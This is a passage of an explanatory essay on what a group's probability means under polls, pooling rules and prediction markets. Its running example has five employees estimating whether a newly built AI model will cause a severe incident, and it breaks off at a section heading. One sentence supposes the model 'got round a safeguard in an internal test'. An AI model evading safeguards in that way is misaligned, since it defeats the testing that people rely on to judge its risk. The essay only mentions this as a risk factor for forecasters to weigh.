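# How the design of polls and prediction markets changes what counts as a group's belief

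## What a group's probability is, and four ways to ask for it

Organisations often want a single probability from several people, such as the chance that a drug passes its trial or that a product ships on time. They can run a poll, in which each person states a number and a formula combines the answers. They can also run a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out only if the event happens, so that the market price can serve as the group's probability. On 16 October 2004, a contract paying $1 if John Kerry won the US presidential election cost 39 cents on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that University of Iowa academics set up for teaching. Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, wrote that the market "believed" Kerry had a 39% chance, with quotation marks around the verb.

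If five colleagues disagree about how likely something is, telling their manager that "the group thinks 10%" could mean several things. Most of them may think 10%. They may have argued and agreed to put their names to 10%. Or a formula may have combined their answers into 10%, a number none of them would have picked. Philosophers have disputed for decades what it is for a group to believe something. They mostly had plain statements in mind, but their accounts also apply to probabilities.

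### Who believes the number?

In a 1975 lecture, Anthony Quinton took talk of a group's beliefs to be an indirect way of talking about its members. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, call the plainest version of this view the simple summative account, on which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. On that account, a market price that matches no trader's own probability is not the group's belief, and the group may have no probability at all, since five people with five different numbers have no majority. Christian List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, is more permissive. He counts as an "aggregate attitude" whatever some rule produces from the members' attitudes or, in a market, from their trades. Someone who thinks an event 60% likely and cares only about average profit will pay up to 60 cents for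 a contract that pays $1 if it happens, so trades carry information about beliefs and a price can represent the market's degree of belief. List adds that there is no fact about a group's aggregate attitude apart from the rule that produced it, so a poll that reports the mean answer may give the group a different belief from one that reports the median.

Margaret Gilbert rejects the summative account. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), she proposed that a group believes something when its members have jointly accepted it. She later described this as a commitment in which the members openly show one another that they are ready to believe something as a body, and each then owes it to the others to speak accordingly. Suppose Joe says "Lovely day!" and Karen agrees to be pleasant. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him that "we" think it's a lovely day. For Gilbert, Karen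 is right about what she and Joe believe together, even if neither of them privately likes the weather. Traders make no such commitment. Each has only bought or sold, and may go on telling everyone that the price is absurd, so the price is not yet a group belief. It could become one, because Gilbert allows that members may commit themselves in advance to whatever a leader declares. A staff could presumably give a market price the same authority, and would then collectively believe a number even if no member privately believed it.

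Gilbert's account has an awkward consequence, which the philosopher Jennifer Lackey illustrated with a tobacco company. In her example, retold in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (Pettigrew 2022), the executives of Philip Morris have all seen conclusive evidence that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens. They see that denying this would be profitable, and jointly adopt the denial as their view. On Gilbert's account, the company now believes the denial, so it does not lie when it repeats it in public. A safety committee that settles on "5%" because a higher number would delay a launch is in much the same position.

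Christian List and Philip Pettit start from action instead. They hold that a group is an agent when its members organise themselves so that the group has beliefs and goals and can act on them. Its beliefs are whichever states of the organisation represent the world and guide behaviour, as beliefs do in a person. Such a belief can differ from what every member thinks. In Pettigrew's example, 100 testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each tester misses one pass, and no two miss the same one, so nobody believes that the batch passed every test. But on each test, 99 of the 100 believe that it passed, so a factory that adopts the majority view on each test will conclude that the batch is safe.

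A market price on its own does not meet List and Pettit's standard. List treats it as a summary with no agent behind it, even though *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) describes conditions under which traders' combined demand for a contract matches that of a single rational "super-agent" whose belief equals the price. But the price can become a company's belief in the functional sense if the company's procedure bases a decision on it. If a product ships only at 10% or below, a price of 12% stops the product, and 12% is then what the company believes, even if no one there agrees. Pettigrew thinks a group need not even be an agent to have beliefs, because official rules can determine what it believes. A jury that obeys an order to ignore inadmissible evidence can believe a defendant innocent while every juror thinks him guilty.

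Another difficulty is that a group's members may not know one another's evidence. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) gives a small example. Exactly one of three outcomes, x, y or z, has occurred. Half of the experts know that it was not y, and the other half know that it was not z. Each expert gives x a probability of 1/2, and a formula that only combines their answers can do no better than 1/2. Anyone who heard the evidence from both halves would be certain of x. So the group's probability of x is 1/2 if it describes what the members think, and 1 if it reflects what they know between them. List makes the same distinction by purpose, holding that an opinion poll should describe what people think, while a prediction market should extract as much information as it can.

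### Paying one person for an honest number

In the simplest mechanism, an organiser asks one forecaster for a probability, waits for the outcome, and pays by a formula called a scoring rule. The rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010), a survey of the field, treats scoring rules as the starting point for market designs as well.

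The Brier score is the squared error (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who says 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. To see why honesty pays, suppose the person's real belief is *p*. Their average score is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the best report is *q* = *p*. A person who believes 10% and reports it expects a score of 0.09, while one who believes 10% but reports zero expects 0.10. If the penalty is instead the plain distance, |*q* − *o*|, the best report is generally not the person's true belief. Reporting 10% then gives an expected penalty of 0.18 and reporting zero gives 0.10, so anyone who thinks a disaster is unlikely does best to report that it is impossible.

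The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to whatever happened, usually multiplied by a constant *b* to turn it into money. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. A forecast of 10% scores ln 0.10 = −2.30 if the event happens and ln 0.90 = −0.11 if it doesn't. Both rules are strictly proper, but the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a forecaster says 1% instead of 10% and the event happens, the Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic score falls from −2.30 to −4.61. At 0.1%, the Brier score is 0.998 and the logarithmic score is −6.91. A forecast of zero for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which is a practical problem when scores are paid in real money.

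### Four ways to get one number from several people

In a prediction poll, everyone states a probability, and a formula such as the mean or the median combines the answers into one. The organiser can still score each person separately. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament in which forecasters answered alone or in teams and the organisers ranked them by Brier score. An iterated poll, also known as the Delphi method, repeats the question over several rounds and shows people the group's earlier answers between rounds. In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008) ran a five-round version in the laboratory and paid all members the same amount, based on the final average. Applied to a yes/no question that starts at 50%, their formula pays each member ln(*a*/0.5) dollars, where *a* is the group's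 final average probability for the outcome that occurred. If the group finishes at 80% and the event happens, everyone gets 47 cents. If it doesn't happen, everyone loses 92 cents.

A double auction works like a stock exchange. Traders post bids to buy and offers to sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, the orders wait in a list (the order book), and a trade takes place whenever somebody accepts one. The exchange only matches buyers with sellers and takes no risk. The economist John Ledyard, in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's book, gives an example from the 1988 US presidential election. A trader pays $1 for one contract each on Bush, Dukakis and "Other", which together always pay $1. The prices are 50, 40 and 10 cents, but this trader gives Bush a 70% chance and "Other" none. So the trader buys a second Bush contract for 60 cents and sells the other two for 35 and 5 cents. The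 trader has now spent a net $1.20 on two contracts that together pay $2 if Bush wins and nothing if he loses. By the trader's own beliefs they are worth $1.40 on average, an expected profit of 20 cents. The trade has also moved the price of Bush from 50 cents to 60. Observers usually take the latest price as the group's probability, although *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (2016) examines whether an analyst can estimate the traders' consensus by also using data beyond the prices of completed trades.

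Parimutuel pools come from the racetrack. All the bets go into one pot, and those who backed the right outcome share it in proportion to what they put in. Suppose bettors have staked $20 on "yes" and $80 on "no" when betting closes. Each dollar on "yes" returns $5 if the event happens, and each dollar on "no" returns $1.25 if it doesn't. The group's probability is the share of the money on "yes", here 20%. Bettors don't know the final odds until the pool closes, because every later bet changes them.

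With a market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson proposed, people trade with an automated market maker instead of with each other. The market maker displays a starting probability, which anyone may change at any time. Whoever changes it agrees to pay the score of the old probability and receive the score of the new one once the outcome is known. With the logarithmic score, a constant *b*, called the liquidity parameter, sets how much it costs to move the display and how much the sponsor can lose. If *b* = $10, a trader who moves the display from 50% to 20% gets 10 × ln(0.8/0.5) = $4.70 if the event does not happen, and pays $9.16 if it does. If a later trader moves the display from 20% to 40% and the event happens, that trader collects $6.93. The market maker then keeps $2.23, the same amount it would have received if one person had moved the display from 50% to 40%. Once the outcome is known,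 the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last probabilities. Hanson (2007) therefore points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a group costs the sponsor no more than an individual.

### Calibration and resolution

People can be honest and still be wrong about the world. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give 60% happen about 60% of the time, and so on. A single event can't show this, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Someone who says 5% on 200 separate questions and sees ten of the events occur is calibrated at 5%, but a team that judges four product launches a year would need fifty years to build up such a record. Calibration alone is also of limited use. If one launch in twenty goes badly, a forecaster who answers 5% every time is calibrated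 but doesn't help anyone tell which launches are risky. The Brier and logarithmic scores are better measures here because they also reward forecasters for telling risky launches from safe ones.

Scores and payouts have to wait for resolution, when somebody decides whether the event happened. Prediction markets need a clear, objective and verifiable outcome, such as who won an election. Chen and Pennock contrast this with the quality of a film, which is subjective, and the extinction of the human race, which nobody could measure. For such questions they describe peer prediction systems, which score people's answers against one another's. List adds that the outcome should ideally be beyond the participants' influence, which is hardly possible when employees forecast the fate of their own product.

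### Five people and one release

Suppose a company has finished an AI model and asks five employees how likely the model is to cause a severe incident within 90 days if released today. (Some AI developers already survey their staff before a release.) Their private estimates are 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Each has the same amount to stake. The company will not release the model if the group's probability exceeds 10%.

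The four mechanisms do not all give the same number from these five beliefs, so the company's decision can depend on which one it uses. Much of the difference comes from how each mechanism treats the person at 60%, who may have seen a test result that the other four have not, or may just be pessimistic. The company also needs a written definition of "severe incident" and someone other than the five to decide whether one has happened. If it holds the model back, the 90 days never start and the five never find out who was right. A sensible organiser would then return every stake, as in the contracts Ledyard describes for a school policy, where traders get their money back if the condition attached to their bet is not met.

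## Theory: what a combined poll answer represents

The company in the five-person example has collected answers of 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. It will hold the model back if the group's probability exceeds 10%, so it needs a pooling rule to turn the five numbers into one. Statisticians have long argued over such rules. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed a literature that was already large enough for an annotated bibliography.

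### Five answers, three results

The obvious rule is the linear pool, a weighted mean of the answers with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is (2 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 60)/5 = 16.4%. Another choice is the median, the middle of the five answers when sorted, which is 5%.

The logarithmic pool takes a little more work. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure. The rule converts every answer to log-odds, averages them and converts the average back:

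(−3.89 − 2.94 − 2.94 − 2.20 + 0.41)/5 = −2.31, and exp(−2.31)/(1 + exp(−2.31)) = 9.0%.

Philosophers usually present the same rule as geometric pooling. They take the geometric mean of the five probabilities that an incident happens (7.9%) and of the five that it doesn't (79.5%), then scale both means up by the same factor so they add to 100%, which also gives 9.0%.

So the company holds the model back if it uses the mean, and releases it if it uses the median or the log-odds average. The difference is due to one person, whose answer of 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 16.4 percentage points. The other four answers average 5.5%.

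The median ignores how far a dissenter is from the others, so it would stay at 5% whether the fifth employee said 11% or 99%. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, consider this an advantage. They cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people at an agricultural fair who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, the ox weighed 1,198, and a few absurd guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have moved the median. But everyone at the fair could look at the ox, whereas one employee may have seen a test result that the others haven't. When the limit is fixed at 10%, using the median of five answers amounts to a majority vote, because the median exceeds the limit only if at least three answers do.

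The rules also differ in how easily one person can push the result. If the fifth employee thinks the others are complacent and says 99% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 24.2% and the log-odds average to 18.6%. Saying 73% would be enough to push the log-odds average over the limit. The median doesn't move, and Dietrich and List prove that nobody can bring a median closer to their own opinion by misreporting that opinion.

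Exaggerated optimism distorts the log-odds average most. If the person at 2% says 0.01%, the mean barely changes, at 16.0%, but the log-odds average drops to 3.3%. If anyone answers exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, and so is the combined answer, whatever the others say. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) therefore allow the rule only for people who give every possible outcome a probability above zero.

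### When everyone learns the same thing

Before the release, an outside team tries to break the model and fails. All five employees agree that this result had an 80% chance if no incident is coming and a 40% chance if one is. By Bayes' rule, each should halve their odds of an incident. The company can pool their updated answers, or it can pool their old answers and halve the pooled odds.

| Rule | Before the test | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
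|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.4% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Log-odds average | 9.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Median | 5.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

With the mean, whether the model ships depends on whether the odds are halved before or after averaging. The order doesn't matter for the log-odds average, because halving the odds subtracts 0.69 from everyone's log-odds and therefore from their average. It also doesn't matter for the median on a single yes/no question with an odd number of people, since halving everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle.

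A pooling rule is called "externally Bayesian" if it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their probabilities are combined. Dietrich and List defend this requirement in their earlier paper because, without it, someone could manipulate the group's probability by choosing when to disclose information. Elkin and Pettigrew add in *Opinion Pooling* that if a company is liable for an injury only when the collective probability it assigned to causing one was above some threshold, an arbitrary choice of order could decide whether it is liable. Albert Madansky proved that a weighted mean meets the requirement in all cases only if one person has all the weight.

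However, failing the test may not be so bad. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, one who thought a horse had probably won yesterday and one who thought it had probably lost. When they learn that it won, the one who expected this has earned more weight. Pooling before updating has that effect. The fifth employee gave the clean test result a 56% chance, and the others gave it between 76% and 79%, so halving the odds of the 16.4% mean amounts to cutting the fifth employee's weight from 20% to 15%. A company that uses the mean can defend either order, but it should choose one before the test results come in.

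The log-odds average is also flawed, because it depends on how finely the organiser divides the outcomes. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two forecasters both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the organiser pools their probabilities for no rain, light rain and heavy rain, the group's chance of no rain comes out above 51%. The same can happen with the five employees. If the form asks separately about misuse incidents and all other severe incidents, four of them might split their probability evenly while the fifth puts 59 of the 60 points on misuse. The log-odds average for any severe incident then falls from 9.0% to 7.5%, while the mean stays at 16.4%.

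With three or more possible outcomes, weighted means are the only rules that base the group's probability of each event solely on members' probabilities of that event and also preserve unanimous opinions. Together with Madansky's theorem, this means that no rule can have both properties and be externally Bayesian, unless it just copies one member. The median is excluded because the medians for three or more outcomes may not add up to 100%. If three people each put 80% on a different candidate and 10% on each of the other two, every candidate's median is 10%, for a total of 30%.

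Risk assessments often break an event into steps, which causes another problem. Suppose one analyst gives attackers an 80% chance of getting past a safeguard and a 10% chance of doing serious harm if they do, while a colleague says 10% and 80%. Both think serious harm is 8% likely, but averaging their estimates for each step and multiplying the averages gives 45% × 45%, or about 20%. Dietrich and List find the same mismatch, for medians as well as means, in experts' estimates of productivity, employment and GDP. An organiser who wants the probability of the final event should therefore ask for it directly, and use the steps to find out why people disagree.

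### Correcting an average that is too cautious

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine that somebody picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, then flips it. A forecaster who sees heads should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters see the same flip land heads, both say 2/3, which is the right answer for the pair. If they see different flips of the coin and both see heads, each still says 2/3, but together they know of two heads, so the right answer is 4/5. The mean, the median and the log-odds average of their answers are 2/3 in both cases.

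The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Start at even odds. Evidence that brings one person to a probability *p* has multiplied the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*). If *n* people each reach *p* through separate evidence, the odds should go up by that factor *n* times, to [*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ. Turning these odds back into a probability gives *p*ⁿ/(*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ), which is 4/5 for two forecasters at 2/3. In practice people's evidence overlaps, so forecasters replace the headcount with a number *a* that fits past results:

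*p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

If everyone has the same evidence, *a* is 1 and the group's number doesn't change. A larger *a* moves the number away from 50%, unless it is already 0%, 50% or 100%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls the formula the Karmarkar equation, after a 1978 paper.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives another reason why average forecasts can be too close to 50%, which is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose considered view is 2% can err upwards by a long way but downwards by only two points, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't affect the median in this way, or arguably the average of the log-odds. But all three are too close to 50% when each forecaster moves their own forecast towards 50% to allow for evidence that others may have.

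With *a* = 2, recalibration lowers the company's mean from 16.4% to 0.164²/(0.164² + 0.836²) = 3.7%, and the company ships the model. Recalibration has made averaged forecasts of international events more accurate, but the result here is oddly lower than four of the five answers. The mean was only as high as 16.4% because of one alarmed person.

### When the correction is wrong

The derivation started at even odds, which is the wrong starting point for a rare event. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure boldness from the base rate instead. If it rains in Phoenix on one day in ten, a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%. If the five employees know that 5% of comparable releases led to a severe incident, their mean of 16.4% is a warning, because its odds are 3.7 times the base odds.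 A correction with *a* = 2 squares that factor and raises the group's probability to 42%.

Working through each person's evidence gives a similar answer. If the base rate is 5%, the two employees who say 5% have learned nothing either way. The employee who says 2% has evidence that cuts the odds to about two fifths, and the one who says 10% has evidence that roughly doubles them. The one who says 60% must have evidence that multiplies the odds by 28.5. If these are separate pieces of evidence, together they multiply the odds by about 23, and the group should be at 55%. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. They recommend it when members' evidence is private, and averaging the log-odds when members interpret the same evidence differently. But the result of multiplicative pooling is very sensitive to the base rate. If the base rate is 10%, the same five answers combine to 5.8%.

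Sometimes the group should adopt the dissenter's number. If the fifth employee has seen everything the other four have, plus a failed test, the best estimate is that employee's 60%. Elkin and Pettigrew make the same exception for the head of an intelligence organisation who sees every report while each officer sees only some. Nobody can tell from the five answers alone whether the fifth employee knows more or is just a pessimist, and the two cases call for opposite corrections.

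The formula can overshoot even when forecasters have separate evidence. One model in Lichtendahl and colleagues' paper has two analysts who know nothing about a lender's default rate and each look at two of its loans. If all four loans defaulted, each analyst should give the next loan a 3/4 chance of default, and somebody who had seen all four should say 5/6. The formula with *a* = 2 gives 9/10. This is too high because either pair of loans already suggests that the lender makes bad loans, so the defaults in the other pair are partly expected. When the experts also share information that the organiser lacks, the best estimate may even be closer to the base rate than their average is. Switching to another kind of average doesn't help much, since *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that means of every kind, including the log-odds average, waste information when forecasters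 disagree. The value of *a* has to come from a track record on similar questions, which a company with a handful of past releases doesn't have.

### What the form allows people to answer

Instead of asking for probabilities, the company could ask, "Is a severe incident more likely than not?" The same five beliefs then produce one yes and four noes, so the group's answer is no. Both that answer and the 20% share of yes votes would be the same if the four had privately thought 49%, so the share is not an estimate of the incident's probability. The threshold in the question also changes the result. All five say yes if the company asks whether the risk is above 1%, two if it asks whether the risk is at least 10%, and one if it asks whether the risk is above 10%.

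Taking a majority vote on each of several yes/no questions can produce a contradictory report. In an example from Dietrich and List, two of three climate experts say that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, and two say that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, yet two deny that it will be ice-free. Each expert's own answers are consistent. A safety checklist that settles every line by majority vote can produce contradictory results in the same way.

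Answers on a verbal scale, such as "unlikely" and "likely", can be ranked, so the organiser can find their median but not their mean. A form that offers only multiples of ten forces the two employees at 5% to choose between 0 and 10%. If both round up, and the person at 2% chooses 0, the mean is 18% and the median is 10%. If both round down, the mean is 14% and the median is 0. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of zero either way, because at least one person has answered zero. For events this unlikely, the form needs finer steps at the bottom of the scale.

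### Asking again: the Delphi procedure

The organiser of a Delphi poll often passes on people's reasons as well as their answers between rounds. The extra rounds help if they bring out evidence. If the fifth employee explains that the model got round a safeguard in an internal test, and the other four agree that this multiplies the odds of an incident by ten, their answers rise to 17%, 34%, 34% and 53%. The mean is now 40%, the log-odds average 38% and the median 34%, so the company holds the model back whichever rule it uses.

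If the organiser shows only numbers, people may move towards each other without learning anything about the model. For example, if the organiser announces the median, 5%, after each round and everyone moves halfway towards it, the mean falls from 16.4% to 10.7% after one revision and to just under 8% after two, so the company ships the model. If the organiser instead announces the mean and everyone moves halfway towards that, the mean stays at 16.4% but the median rises from 5% to 10.7% in one step, so a company that uses the median would now hold the model back. In both cases the answers look more unanimous, which is misleading because the agreement comes from copying.

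Revision also changes how much recalibration the final average needs. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends little or none for people who work closely together, and a lot for people with very different sources. Once the five have heard one another's reasons, each person's answer already reflects most of the evidence, so pushing the average further out would count that evidence twice. An organiser who runs several rounds should therefore ask for reasons as well as numbers, and keep the first-round answers, which are the only ones people gave independently.

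## Theory: what a double-auction price and parimutuel odds represent

Whoever runs a poll chooses the formula that combines the answers, but nobody chooses a formula for a market price. The price depends on how many contracts each person wants to buy or sell, which depends on what they believe, how much money they have and how much of it they are willing to lose.

Suppose the company gives each of its five employees $100 and opens a double auction in a contract that pays $1 if there is a severe incident. Assume for now that the five keep their beliefs of 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60% whatever the price, and that each trades as if their own orders did not affect it. The market clears at the price where the number of contracts some employees want to buy equals the number the others want to sell.

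### Cautious traders and bold ones

At a price *p*, someone who starts with *m* dollars and buys *x* contracts ends up with *m* + *x*(1 − *p*) if there is an incident and *m* − *xp* if there isn't. How many contracts they want depends on how they feel about gains and losses, which economists describe with a utility function. With logarithmic utility only proportional changes matter, so doubling your money is as good as halving it is bad. A trader of this kind who believes that an incident has probability *p*ᵢ will choose *x* to maximise

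*p*ᵢ ln(*m* + *x*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) ln(*m* − *xp*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = *m*(*p*ᵢ − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

A negative *x* means that the trader sells. The size of the trade is proportional to the trader's money and to the gap between their belief and the price. When the market clears, purchases and sales cancel out, so the sum of *m*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *p*) over all traders is zero, and

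*p* = Σ*m*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ*m*ᵢ.

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by each trader's money. The five employees have equal stakes, so the price is 16.4 cents, the mean of their poll answers. The fifth employee buys 318 contracts for about $52, and the other four sell 105, 83, 83 and 47.

Risk-neutral traders care only about their average profit, so they spend all their money on contracts if the price, *p*, is below their belief, and sell as many as their money can cover if it is above. If people whose beliefs exceed the price hold a share *s* of all the money, *M*, they want *sM*/*p* contracts. The rest lose 1 − *p* on each contract they sell if an incident happens, so they can sell (1 − *s*)*M*/(1 − *p*). The two numbers are equal only if *p* = *s*, so the price is the share of the money held by people whose beliefs exceed it.

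In the example the price is 20 cents because the fifth employee has a fifth of the money. That employee buys 500 contracts, and each of the others sells 125. The price would be the same if the fifth employee believed 21% or 99%, or if the other four all believed 19%. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, proved the result for a large population of risk-neutral traders with limited budgets. In such a market the price is a percentile of the traders' beliefs, not an average. At 20 cents, 80% of the money belongs to people who think the event is less than 20% likely.

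### Manski's bounds

An observer who sees a price of 20 cents therefore learns rather little about the average belief. The average is lowest, at 0.2 × 20% = 4%, if the people with 80% of the money are sure that there won't be an incident and the others are barely above 20%. It is highest, at 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36%, if the people with 80% of the money are just below 20% and the others are certain of an incident. Manski showed that, for a price *p*, the average must lie between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*² and can be anywhere in that range.

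The range is widest in percentage points at a price of 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. Manski therefore regards prices near zero or one as very informative about the average. They are less helpful to someone with a risk limit. At a price of 10 cents, which is the company's limit, the average belief could be anywhere between 1% and 19%. The company would need a price of 5.1 cents or less to be sure that the average is no higher than 10%, and a price of at least 31.6 cents to be sure that it is above 10%.

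### The replies to Manski

Manski circulated a first draft in 2004, and other economists soon objected to his assumption that traders are risk-neutral, since few people would bet everything they have on a small disagreement with the price. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, used a family of utility functions in which a single coefficient measures how much people dislike risk. A coefficient of 0 describes Manski's traders, and a coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility. Gjerstad proved that when the coefficient is 1, the price equals the average belief however beliefs are distributed, provided that wealth and beliefs are unrelated. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) later proved that no other utility function has this property.

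With other coefficients the price misses the average in a predictable direction. For beliefs spread symmetrically around their average, Gjerstad found that bolder traders produce a price closer to 50% than the average belief, and more cautious traders produce a price further from 50%. The five employees' beliefs are lopsided, but the same pattern holds:

| Attitude to risk | Clearing price |
|---|---|
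| Risk-neutral (coefficient 0) | 20.0% |
| Coefficient 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Logarithmic utility (coefficient 1) | 16.4% |
| Coefficient 2 | 13.0% |
| Coefficient 5 | 10.5% |
| Same dollar bets at any level of wealth | 9.0% |

The last row describes people with exponential utility, who bet the same number of dollars whether they are rich or poor. Each wants a number of contracts proportional to the difference between their own log-odds and the log-odds of the price. If they all dislike risk equally, the market clears at the average of their log-odds. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) obtains the same geometric pooling for such traders when they deal repeatedly with an automated market maker. So a poll's organiser chooses between the mean and the log-odds average, while in a market the choice depends on the traders' attitudes to risk.

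Gjerstad thought such differences would usually be small. He considered Manski's two extreme camps less plausible than single-peaked beliefs, where most traders are near the middle. For one set of single-peaked beliefs, the price was within 0.8 cents of the average belief when he used coefficients between 0.68 and 0.97, a range an earlier study had estimated from economic data. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reached a similar conclusion and called Manski's assumptions a worst case. When they spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average, except with risk-neutral traders.

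They also had some evidence about real beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the Tradesports exchange, while in polls about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the average belief that would fit both facts under various assumptions about risk and the spread of beliefs, and every estimate was between 54% and 59%. Their larger dataset had about 1.4 million forecasts from a free contest in which players gave probabilities for American football games and received points under a quadratic scoring rule. Prices on betting exchanges were generally close to the players' average forecast. Where they differed, the price was further from 50%, which was consistent with a coefficient of about 5. But the players did not set the prices, so the comparison depends on the players and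 the bettors having similar beliefs.

This defence is hard to apply to the five employees. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves warn that prices may mislead when they are close to zero or one and when beliefs are very dispersed. The employees' answers, four low and one of 60%, are closer to Manski's two camps than to a distribution with a single peak. Each employee's trades would also affect the price too much to ignore, unlike a shopper's purchases.

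The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected more bluntly that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief, only that it predicts well, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. This is a reasonable answer for elections, where anyone can compare prices with results. A company that has released only a handful of models has too few results to check its market this way, so it has more reason to care about what the price represents.

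Manski accepted in the final version of his paper that the relationship depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which analyses contracts on US inflation, finds that actual prices also reflect trading fees, gaps between bids and offers, thin order books and out-of-date quotes. A one-cent fee hardly matters to someone trading at 50 cents, but it would deter anyone who wanted to correct a price from 2 cents to 3.

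### When traders learn from the price

So far the five employees have ignored what they might learn about one another from the price. Economists call the result a prior information equilibrium, in which traders act only on their own information, treat the price as fixed and don't revise their beliefs when they see it. In a rational expectations equilibrium, traders work out from the price what everyone else knows, and the price reflects all of it. *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) treats the two as opposite ends of a scale.

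In the earlier puzzle, half of the experts have ruled out y, the other half have ruled out z, and the answer is x. If they have logarithmic utility and equal stakes, and infer nothing from the prices, x costs 50 cents and y and z cost 25 cents each. But an expert who has ruled out y thinks z is worth 50 cents, and may wonder why it costs only 25. The explanation must be that others have ruled out z, which leaves x. Experts who have ruled out z can reason the same way from the price of y, and when they all do so, x rises to $1.

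By the same reasoning, the price of an incident could be well above 20 cents. If the base rate is 5% and the five employees' evidence is separate, the rational expectations price is about 55 cents, which is what multiplicative pooling gives. The prior information price with logarithmic utility is 16.4 cents. This gap is much larger than any in the table, so for this company it matters more whether the traders learn from each other than how cautious they are.

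If traders learn only a little from the price, the price may not change. Suppose the risk-neutral employees see a price of 20 cents and each moves their belief halfway towards it. Their beliefs become 11%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 15% and 40%. Everyone is still on the same side of the price, so they make the same trades and the price stays at 20 cents. Manski proved this for any kind of learning that leaves everyone on the same side of the price.

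For the price to reach 55 cents, the others must believe that the fifth employee has seen evidence they haven't. Yu and colleagues divide theories of prediction markets into two groups. In the first, traders start from a common prior, so they would all agree if they had the same information. Any disagreement is then a sign that somebody knows something the others don't, and prices converge on a shared belief. In the second, people have different opinions and trade on them. If the fifth employee is only a pessimist, colleagues who take the high price as evidence will worry more for no reason. Mantovani and Filippin found that traders in their laboratory markets moved their beliefs towards the price rather than towards the truth.

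Prices can also react too little to news. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, showed that this happens even to the rational expectations price when risk-neutral traders start with different opinions and can invest only a limited amount. If all five employees read a report that multiplies the odds of an incident by ten, their beliefs rise to 17%, 34%, 34%, 53% and 94%. Two of the five are now above 40%, so the price is 40 cents. Multiplying the odds implied by the old price by ten would have given 71%. The price rises less than that because, as it goes up, an optimist's $100 buys fewer contracts, while a pessimist risks less on each contract and can sell more.

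### Why anyone would trade

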